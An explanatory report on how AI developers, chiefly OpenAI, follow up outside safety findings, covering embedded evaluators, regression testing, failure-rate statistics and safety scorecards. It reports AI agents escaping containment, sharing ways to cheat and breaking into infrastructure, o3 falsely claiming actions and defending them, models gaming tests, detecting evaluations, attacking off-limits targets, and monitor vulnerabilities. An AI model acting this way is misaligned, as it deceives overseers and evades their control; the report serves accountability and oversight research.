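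A longer visit would have allowed more manual checking, and using a model from another company would have removed one obvious conflict of interest. The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. Their broad findings are more reliable than the individual anecdotes because they rest on several kinds of evidence, while the team could not fully check some of the anecdotes.

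### What the scope left out

The agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff spotted an escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents also broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation did not cover the events in May or the later break-in. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.

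A reader judging OpenAI's response needs to know about a failed cleanup, because it is better evidence of the company's ability to fix the problem than the details of the attack are. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important parts, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. He thought the break-in at OpenAI mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem.

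OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months, though in less depth. Wijk and colleagues neither saw it before publication nor checked its claims. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but it does not show that OpenAI's repairs worked.

The agreed questions also did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Soon afterwards, in late August, two outsiders, Von Arx and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, found some evidence of one on the public internet. OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming site in May, using it to exchange ways to cheat. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks without disclosing them. Ordinary searching was still useful, even after OpenAI had granted deep access on its own terms.

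### Who controlled the report

OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report contained more than 100, so they paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. Readers can see where material is missing and why, but they cannot judge it for themselves.

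OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their editing decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Their disclosure is unusually frank, and it shows that a company can influence a report without demanding anything improper.

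In a statement quoted in the New York Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had supported publication and that the collaboration set an important precedent. OpenAI did extend the visits, supply more data and allow embarrassing facts to be published. The work was a valuable investigation of the agents' behavior, but it was not an independent review of OpenAI's response, which the investigators had agreed not to assess.

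### Standards and embedded evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Six days in OpenAI's offices would be near the bottom of that scale. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove. This approach suits checks of a developer's response to an external finding, because a developer that says it has fixed a problem is making a safety claim.

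The AI Evaluator Forum's letter concentrates on the terms under which evaluators work. It asks for several evaluators with different expertise, access similar to that of senior employees who assess the same risks, protection from retaliation, and the right to speak directly to the company's board. The company could redact a report only temporarily and only to protect specified interests, such as customers' data and public safety. The letter cites a fuller set of terms, the voluntary AEF-1 standard, and names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research lab Transluce as early adopters.

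Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. The table shows the main arrangements that followed, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

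| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Internal systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether selected models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
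| OpenAI: METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for behaviors such as deception | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models during training, to find the causes of unwanted behavior | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish what it finds |

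METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the Forum's conditions. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the withheld information. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights for now.

One of those evaluators is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so whether it counts as independent under the Forum's test depends partly on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

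OpenAI announced its four evaluators on November 16. Critics quickly compared the terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Von Arx said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to additional staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded, correctly on the published terms, that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

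These programs are too new to show whether embedded evaluators will verify repairs. An earlier trial at OpenAI suggests that evaluators may need an explicit right to do so. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the patches when they published their summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions in it. Contracts for this work should guarantee that evaluators can return to check repairs and that the results are published.

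### Developers' reasons for limits

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict outsiders. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors. That risk justifies controls on where evaluators work and what they publish, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the information from them altogether. In the trial at OpenAI, for example, the researchers used company devices that never left the building.

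Privacy is a good reason to withhold customers' conversations, and the Forum's letter allows an exception for them. The evaluator may still need to know how many customers a flaw affected. A developer can run a search that the evaluator designs, let the evaluator watch, and return only the counts. During the Hugging Face investigation, an OpenAI researcher helped the team examine a sample of 18.8 million entries that were not in its own dataset.

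Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the details of a model's training may be both commercially valuable and the cause of the flaw. Companies also fear that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that outside safety assessors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the company's protocols, which include cooling-off periods and a process for disputes. Such rules address the fear of leaks, so a developer that has them needs another reason to hide information from the evaluator.

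Cost is a serious objection for small developers, but only the most severe cases need an investigation as large as the Hugging Face team's. That investigation used about $400,000 of computing in six days and took up the time of researchers who were still handling the incident. Checking one repaired flaw may take only an afternoon and a few hundred requests.

Developers also want time to fix a flaw before evaluators publish it. OpenAI included this request in the principles for outside assessors that it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The request is reasonable if the delay has an end date, as it does in software security. Without one, a developer could postpone a report indefinitely by not finishing the repair.

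Stricter terms might lead companies to stop inviting outsiders, as the Hugging Face investigators feared, but that risk exists only while access is voluntary. Illinois' SB 315 is one attempt to bring outside checks into state law. OpenAI would prefer the federal government to lead, and argues in OpenAI's case for state and federal action that no state can fully match federal expertise, resources and access. This is a fair argument about who should test models for national-security risks, but it is less persuasive against a state law that requires developers to hire qualified auditors, since the state would not have to run the tests. If CAISI does take the lead, it should publish its own retest results, which it did not do in its 2025 statement on ChatGPT Agent.

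## Following the problem through later model releases

A retest applies only to the version tested, and developers replace versions quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists seven cards that the company published or updated between August 26 and November 5, 2026. A company that fixed a flaw in the spring may be selling a different model by the autumn that nobody has checked for that flaw.

### Why a fix can disappear

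A new release may start from a new *base model*, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training. Corrections trained into the old model don't carry over automatically, so the developer has to repeat that training. Some safeguards outside the model need rebuilding too. For example, OpenAI uses classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity suggesting it is about to write something harmful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), those patterns differ between models, so the company trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one.

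A developer can also undo a fix by changing what it rewards in training. OpenAI believes it did this in the GPT-4o update that it rolled back because the model flattered users.

Instructions are even easier to lose, because anyone who writes a new system prompt can leave them out. OpenAI gave its models office tasks designed to tempt them into unintended actions, with and without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with such actions, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. Omitting the policy from a product would therefore increase unauthorized transactions much more with Sol than with Astra.

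New tools can let a model take harmful actions that it could previously only describe. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card might commit fraud rather than just explain how to do it. OpenAI's tests of agents therefore score what the model does as well as what it writes.

Finally, the same model can behave differently in another product. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on Astra and keep working for long periods. OpenAI tested whether they stayed within their permissions over a series of tasks. It found moderate violations in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. A developer that had fixed a flaw in short sessions would need to test the fix again in a product like this. Versions tuned for a special purpose, such as coding, also need their own tests. When Google said in 2025 that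 it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune warned that tuned versions can behave very differently from the base model.

### When a finding concerns an older model

Developers often reply that a finding concerns an older model. That reply is relevant if nobody can use the model anymore. It matters much less if the developer still offers the model through its API, if other companies' apps run on it, or if people have downloaded it. Even when the old model is gone, the developer may need to help anyone it harmed.

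The reply isn't evidence of improvement, because a newer model can be better overall and worse on the point in question. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work. Its monitoring system flagged 73 of Sol's responses for serious misbehavior and 34 of Astra's, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and keys. On reasoning of a similar length, Astra also followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This ability could help a model hide misbehavior from monitors.

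If it were always enough for a developer to reply that a newer model has replaced the one tested, few outside findings would count. Researchers can take months to design, run and publish a test, and by then the model is often out of date. The developer has the new model first and could run the researchers' requests on it before release. In a useful reply, the developer would give both models' failure rates under the same conditions and say who can still use the old one.

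A single model name can also cover versions with different safety scores. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3. The later version's safety score rose from 0.785 to 0.910 for exploitative sexual content and fell from 0.933 to 0.925 for extremism. A finding about "GPT-5" is therefore hard to follow up unless the finder specifies which version they tested. OpenAI also warns that the comparison figures in its system cards for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so the figures may already reflect fixes made after an outsider's test.

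### A record that outlasts the model

A *regression test* is a test that the developer reruns on each release to see whether a fixed problem has returned. The developer needs a record linking those runs to the original report. The example in this table is invented.

| Entry | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | A code that stays the same when models are renamed, and that the finder also receives | F-2026-014 |
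| Original test | The finder's requests and scoring rule, unchanged | 100 requests; any partial help counts as a failure |
| Unseen variants | New requests of the same kind, hidden from the people who train the model | 200 requests, some of them replaced for each release |
| Versions tested | Exact version, product, tools, system prompt and reasoning setting | 2.1 and 3.0, in the app with default settings |
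| Rates with uncertainty | Failures and trials for each version, with an interval for the change | 24 of 100, then 12 of 100; a fall of 1.5 to 22.5 points |
| Status | Open, or closed for a stated reason, with the result that would reopen it | Open, because the rate is still 12% |

Good reasons to close an item include evidence that the finding was wrong, the withdrawal of every affected version, and a low failure rate on unseen variants over several releases. A new release alone is not a good reason. The developer should keep running the test after closing the item, since regression tests are meant to catch the return of problems that seemed solved.

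Running the original test on a newer model is called a *replay*. It gives the most direct comparison with the first result, but it works less well for long conversations because the tester wrote each later message in response to the old model's answers. Those messages may make no sense after the new model's answers. OpenAI avoided this problem in its comparison of coding tasks by keeping each conversation fixed and generating only the final turn. The developer would need an adaptive test to learn whether Astra would have avoided the trouble earlier in the conversation or caused some of its own.

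The record should include the reasoning setting because developers don't always use the same one. OpenAI runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys and capability tests at the highest, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Several of the main alignment results in the Astra card come from the highest setting. A difference between rates from the two documents could therefore come from the setting instead of the model.

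The test can also change. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a task that needs a web search, disables the search tool and checks whether the model admits this. In the main text of the Astra card, Sol's failure rate is ten times Astra's. OpenAI later updated the test and added an appendix that gives rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 49. It also ran older models on the updated tests, which a developer has to do to keep a series of results comparable.

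OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that the company runs regression tests for jailbreaks. The full card reports "no material regressions" on the historical jailbreaks tested, but it doesn't list them or give their number. Someone who reported a jailbreak in 2025 therefore can't tell whether OpenAI tested it. If the jailbreak had a permanent identifier, that person could check without OpenAI having to publish the jailbreak itself.

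### Published tests and private ones

Once a test is online, its questions can end up in the next model's training data. A developer may also train on them deliberately as part of a fix. In both cases, the model may learn to handle the published questions without improving on similar ones.

OpenAI suspects that something like this inflated Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models exploit known software flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that instead. On OpenAI's private version, which contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, its best success rate was 31.5%. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to memory, because the newer flaws may be harder and the two figures may measure success differently.

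The same precaution works for safety tests. A finder could publish some requests, keep others private and compare how much failures fall on each set. OpenAI does something similar in its jailbreak tests, where half the prompts come from an attacking model that it didn't use to generate training data. It also built several of its alignment tests after Astra's training was complete.

A company may record private test requests whenever a finder sends them to its servers, so the finder should regularly replace some of them or get a promise that the company won't train on them. Even a secret test can contain hints about its answers. OpenAI retired a private biology test partly because some early versions of its model had used a label in the test software, which included the words "single_true", to work out how many correct answers each question had.

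### Comparing failure rates across versions

Suppose that 24 of 100 trials fail on the old model and 12 of 100 fail on the new one, with a separate random sample of requests for each. The failure rate has fallen by 12 percentage points. The standard error of that difference comes from adding the variances of the two rates:

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.054

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10.5 points, so the approximate 95% interval for the fall is 1.5 to 22.5 points. The developer has reasonable evidence of some improvement, but it can't be confident that it has halved the problem, because the true fall could be very small.

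If both models are tested on the same 100 prompts, neither can get an easier set by chance. The uncertainty then depends on how many prompts gave different results on the two models. If only the old model fails on *b* of the *n* prompts and only the new one fails on *c*, the failure rate falls by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. Totals of 24 failures on the old model and 12 on the new one can therefore give different confidence intervals, depending on how many prompts both models fail.

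| Failed on both | Failed only on the old model | Failed only on the new model | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 4.5 to 19.5 points |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 1.5 to 22.5 points |
| 0 | 24 | 12 | 0.5 to 23.5 points |

The interval is narrowest when both models tend to fail on the same prompts, which is common if some prompts are harder than others. Readers can't do this calculation from the totals alone, so developers and finders should publish the result for each prompt, or at least the counts in the table. These intervals also assume one run per prompt. Ten runs each of ten prompts give less information than one run each of a hundred, because runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results.

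Testing a new model only on prompts that failed on the old one can show an improvement that isn't real. Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of failing each time it is run, on either model. A finder tries 1,000 prompts once on the old model and keeps the 100 or so that fail. About 10 of those will fail on the new model, which looks like a 90% reduction even though the failure rate hasn't changed. Running the selected prompts again on the old model would expose the mistake, because about 10 would fail there too.

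A related problem arises when a test uses attacks designed to beat earlier models. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI said it expected low scores from earlier models because the attacks were designed to defeat them. The result is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks, but it doesn't show how Astra would do against attacks designed to beat it. Astra also scored better on OpenAI's adaptive tests, which are more informative about this.

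A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. In OpenAI's comparison of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where neither model showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This was a good check, but it can't detect a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it. Fewer mentions aren't necessarily reassuring either. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI itself warned in its system card against treating this as simply good news.

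### GPT-5 and the self-harm prompts

In October 2025, CCDH published a comparison of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, CCDH sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. CCDH counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 (53%) and 52 from GPT-4o (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its responses, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

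CCDH suspected that a change in training was the cause. OpenAI had replaced outright refusals with "safe completions", in which the model tries to give as much help as it safely can. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarizes CCDH's claim that the new method was worse at preventing unsafe answers. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differed in many other ways, so comparing their answers can't isolate the cause.

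The rise in harmful answers is less certain than the headline suggested. If CCDH had used separate samples of prompts, the interval for the nine-point difference would run from about −3 to 22 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With the same prompts for both models, the interval excludes zero only if no more than 31 of the 120 prompts gave different results on the two models. The change in how often the models encouraged further conversation is far too large to be due to chance. Whether that change was harmful depends on what the models offered, since an offer to help find a crisis line also encourages further conversation.

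OpenAI gave a version of the older-model reply, saying that the study didn't reflect improvements it had made in early October, including an updated GPT-5. Later that month, it reported that the October version met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. In a separate review, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

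These results are good evidence of progress on OpenAI's own test, which contained far more conversations than CCDH's, but they don't show how the October version would have answered CCDH's 120 prompts. The two groups may have defined a harmful answer differently, and CCDH's main complaint was that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o when both were judged by the same rule. Running CCDH's prompts on the October version would have addressed that complaint directly and cost very little.

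By September 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra on longer self-harm conversations with a simulated user, and it reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's discussion of these tests doesn't mention CCDH. It also leaves out GPT-4o and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so readers can't use it to measure progress since CCDH's finding.

### The actions o3 claimed to have taken

In April 2025, Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have done things it couldn't do. In one conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer. When users questioned such claims, o3 often defended them with more invented detail. Transluce found the first cases by hand, then used AI agents to look for others in many more conversations with the model. It found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often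 than its ordinary GPT models, and suggested that the way OpenAI rewarded the reasoning models in training might be partly responsible. Because the agents were looking for the behavior, the results don't show how often ordinary users would have seen it.

OpenAI's safety document for o3, as quoted by Willison (2025), gave a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 and 16% for the older o1 on PersonQA, an OpenAI test of factual claims about people. This result is easy to confuse with Transluce's, which concerned a model misreporting its own work, such as by falsely claiming to have run a program. PersonQA measures factual errors, such as getting someone's birthplace wrong, and a fix for those might do nothing to stop a model from misreporting its work.

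When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published measurements much closer to Transluce's finding. It estimated that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was deceptive in 2.1% of responses in typical ChatGPT conversations, compared with 4.8% for o3. On coding tasks designed to provoke deception, the rate fell from 47.4% for o3 to 16.5% for GPT-5. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% for GPT-5.

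A year later, the behavior was still there in some conditions. In the test with the disabled search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't admit that it couldn't search in 77.8% of cases. OpenAI ran that test without the standard instructions that discourage such deception in its own products, so users would probably have seen it less often. Astra's rate was much lower, at 1.6%. On the coding-deception test in the main text of the Astra card, Sol's rate was four times Astra's.

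The tests, settings and scoring may all have changed between releases, so these results don't establish that the problem improved with GPT-5, returned with GPT-5.6 Sol and improved again with Astra. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards. It would need to run one unchanged test on every model from o3 to Astra to find out whether the problem had returned. The Astra card reports tests for the kind of behavior Transluce described but doesn't mention Transluce in that section. OpenAI may have taken up Transluce's finding without naming the source, or it may have found the same problem independently, and the card doesn't show which.

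### What system cards report about outside findings

To check whether a developer has followed up an outside finding, a reader can search the developer's latest system card for the finder's name, the behavior, and terms such as "regression" and "previously reported". The reader can then check each match for results from the old and new models on the same test. The table shows the results of this search for OpenAI's Astra card. It covers three uninvited or critical findings and some of the outside tests and reports the card describes.

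| Outside source | Named in the card? | Retested on Astra? | Results for the old and new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, a security company: attacks from its 2026 contests | Yes | Yes | At least one success in 15 attempts: 27.0% for Sol, 8.5% for Astra |
| Apollo Research: falsified data in a simulated research task | Yes | Yes | 36 of 100 runs for Sol, 17 of 10,000 for Astra |
| SecureBio: harmful biology requests | Yes | Yes | Refused 66.2% for Sol, 82.9% for Astra |
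| Users who reported factual errors | As a group | Yes, including the specific errors | Shown in a chart |
| People who reported earlier jailbreaks | No | Yes, for an unstated number | No material regressions, without rates |
| METR: cheating by Sol in software tests | No | Related behavior only | Attacks on off-limits systems in a hacking test: 55.4% for Sol, none for Astra |
| Transluce: actions o3 claimed to have taken | No | Related behavior only | OpenAI's own deception tests |
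| CCDH: self-harm prompts | No | Related behavior only | OpenAI's own self-harm tests |

OpenAI reports comparable figures mostly for organizations that worked with it on testing Astra. For findings from other organizations, the card may include a test of a related behavior without connecting it to the finding. METR's case is less clear, because OpenAI had invited its evaluation of Sol. METR found that its measurement of Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains its own test of cheating by referring to the attack on Hugging Face rather than to METR's finding.

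Comparable figures can still give a false sense of security. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated, so Apollo believed that the low rate of misbehavior provided little evidence about whether Astra was safe. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique, argues that some of the card's claims about alignment go beyond the evidence. The alignment paragraph in the short safety overview leaves out the full card's caution about test awareness, so readers should check the card before relying on the overview.

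UK AISI's new test, based on real cases in which AI models had attacked open-source software projects, shows why the old model's result matters. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The card gives no result for Sol. The Next Web later reported UK AISI figures of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The conditions may differ from the card's, but Astra, the newer model, was clearly worse on this measure.

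A reader has to search several Google DeepMind documents to follow a problem. The company's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash model card for more about known limitations. According to its *Frontier safety*, full results are in separate safety reports, and the model cards contain summaries. Outside testers can also be hard to identify. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named those who tested Gemini 3, so nobody could ask them to confirm the company's account.

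This comparison doesn't include Anthropic's latest system card or the card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google updated on October 13, 2026, so it can't show which of the three developers follows up outside findings best.

A finding's absence from a card doesn't prove that the developer ignored it. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of a longer internal report, and the company may have rerun CCDH's prompts without publishing the results. The finder can ask the developer for the test record, or rerun the original prompts on the new model if it is publicly available.

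## How published scorecards rate developers' responses

Tracing how one company followed up a few findings can take hours of reading, and people who buy or regulate AI products usually need to compare several companies. Scorecards make that easier by publishing ratings of several developers against the same *indicators*, the specific practices or facts that the raters look for. The main scorecards contain a good deal of information about whether developers have a way to receive outside reports, but much less about what developers did with the reports they received.

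### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. FLI collected evidence until June 3, 2026. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

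This was the fourth edition. FLI published the earlier ones in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, so anyone using the grades should check whether a winter edition has replaced them.

FLI's staff compiled grading sheets that listed the evidence on each indicator for each company. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then read the sheets and the survey replies, and each gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. FLI described what each grade should mean but set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert could base a grade mainly on benchmark results and another mainly on lawsuits. FLI averaged the experts' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

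| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

FLI's text gives OpenAI a C+ at one point, but its table gives a C, which fits the other grades. FLI appears to round down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7).

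The Current Harms domain has nine indicators. Four are collections of safety benchmarks, and three cover watermarks, user privacy and protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The last two, on safety incidents and military use, are new in this edition. FLI had no benchmark results for Meta's model, so reviewers graded Meta on five indicators and the other companies on up to nine. Alibaba Cloud's C- partly reflects benchmark results that reviewers called "stronger than expected". The Current Harms grade could easily mislead readers who take it as a measure of how a company handles harm.

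### Incidents and responses in the index

The index's new indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", comes closest to covering external findings. FLI explains that companies' safety measures are "ultimately tested by real-world failures". For each company, it listed publicly reported incidents that involved or could have involved serious harm, and described the company's response. The indicator covers whether harm occurred and whether the company disclosed it and took corrective action.

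| Company | Events listed | Response recorded | Outside check of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A spying campaign that used Claude Code; the possible use of Claude in a US strike that hit a school in Iran | Banned the spies' accounts, notified victims and authorities, and published a report; neither confirmed nor denied a role in the strike | None listed |
| OpenAI | Two shootings and a series of poisonings whose suspects had reportedly used ChatGPT; lawsuits over an overdose and a suicide | Apologized after one shooting and changed its rules for alerting the police; denied responsibility for the other; said it had replaced the version in the overdose case | None listed |
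| Google DeepMind | Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm linked to Gemini and to the chatbots of another company, Character.AI | Said that Character.AI ran its own models, and that Gemini had referred the user to a crisis line many times | None listed |
| xAI | Sexualized images of real people, including children, made with Grok | Blamed users, then restricted some image edits on X | Investigations found that Grok's separate app could still make such images |

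These events have little in common. In the spying campaign, people misused a working product, and Anthropic itself discovered the misuse. The lawsuits make allegations, some of them untested in court. The question about the strike is how a customer used the model. FLI's entries for DeepSeek and Mistral include hackers' attacks on the companies, in which no model misbehaved. Only the Grok images are clearly a product failure that outsiders could reproduce and retest after the company announced a fix.

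FLI does not publish a score for this indicator, or separate scores for the harm and the response. Reviewers could reasonably give the same grade to a company that ignores a minor incident and one that responds very well to a terrible incident, and a reader could not tell the two cases apart.

OpenAI's entry for the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people, shows what is missing. According to reports that FLI cites, 12 OpenAI employees had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI instead banned the account, eight months before the attack, and the suspect opened a second one that OpenAI did not detect. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police, brought in mental-health experts and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement.

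These changes are relevant because they address the decision that went wrong. But the entry leaves out two facts that would help a reader judge the response: whether a banned user can still return with a new account, and whether the new criteria would have led OpenAI to alert the police in this case. OpenAI said in its survey reply that it has formal plans for incidents and can quickly restore an earlier model worldwide, but neither measure would stop a banned user from opening another account.

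Of the four entries in the table, only xAI's includes an outside check of the company's fix. That check went badly for xAI, as did the tests by Reuters. FLI lists no tests of the other three companies' changes, so the lack of a failed check in their entries is not evidence that the changes worked.

The four entries also omit several findings that researchers and campaigners published before FLI's cut-off date, including CCDH's tests of chatbots, Transluce's report on o3 and Palisade's shutdown experiments. FLI's definition includes potential harm, so it could have covered some of these, but the entries mostly follow lawsuits and news coverage. The clearest external finding in the indicator is Wiz's discovery of DeepSeek's exposed database.

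FLI acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company's statement in the index therefore usually counts only as an assertion on the evidence scale used here, whatever grade the reviewers gave.

### How much a response can change the overall score

If reviewers weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, each would count for 1/54 of the overall score, since the domain counts for one sixth. Raising a company from F to A on the incident indicator would then add 4/54, or about 0.07 points, to its overall score. xAI's score would rise from 0.65 to 0.72, enough to change its F to a D-, but xAI would still be in seventh place.

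FLI does not use equal weights, so this is only an illustration. The same improvement would add nothing if every reviewer ignored the indicator, and about 0.67 points if every reviewer based the whole domain grade on it. The true effect is somewhere in between and can differ between companies. According to FLI, documented harms lowered the grades of some companies with good benchmark results, so at least some reviewers took incidents seriously.

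Two indicators in other domains are also relevant to outside reports. One covers rewards for people who find flaws, and the other covers reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies. With equal weights, these two and the incident indicator would together make up about 6% of the overall score, so a company could handle outside findings very badly and still rank first in the index.

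### Other scorecards and the evidence they accept

Academic scorecards rely less on judgment than FLI's because they use yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. OpenAI and Google prepared reports on their own practices, while the researchers compiled Anthropic's from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. All three companies were in a middle group that averaged 36 out of 100.

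The second academic scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scores 16 companies against eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in 2023. One of these was to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The paper turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%.

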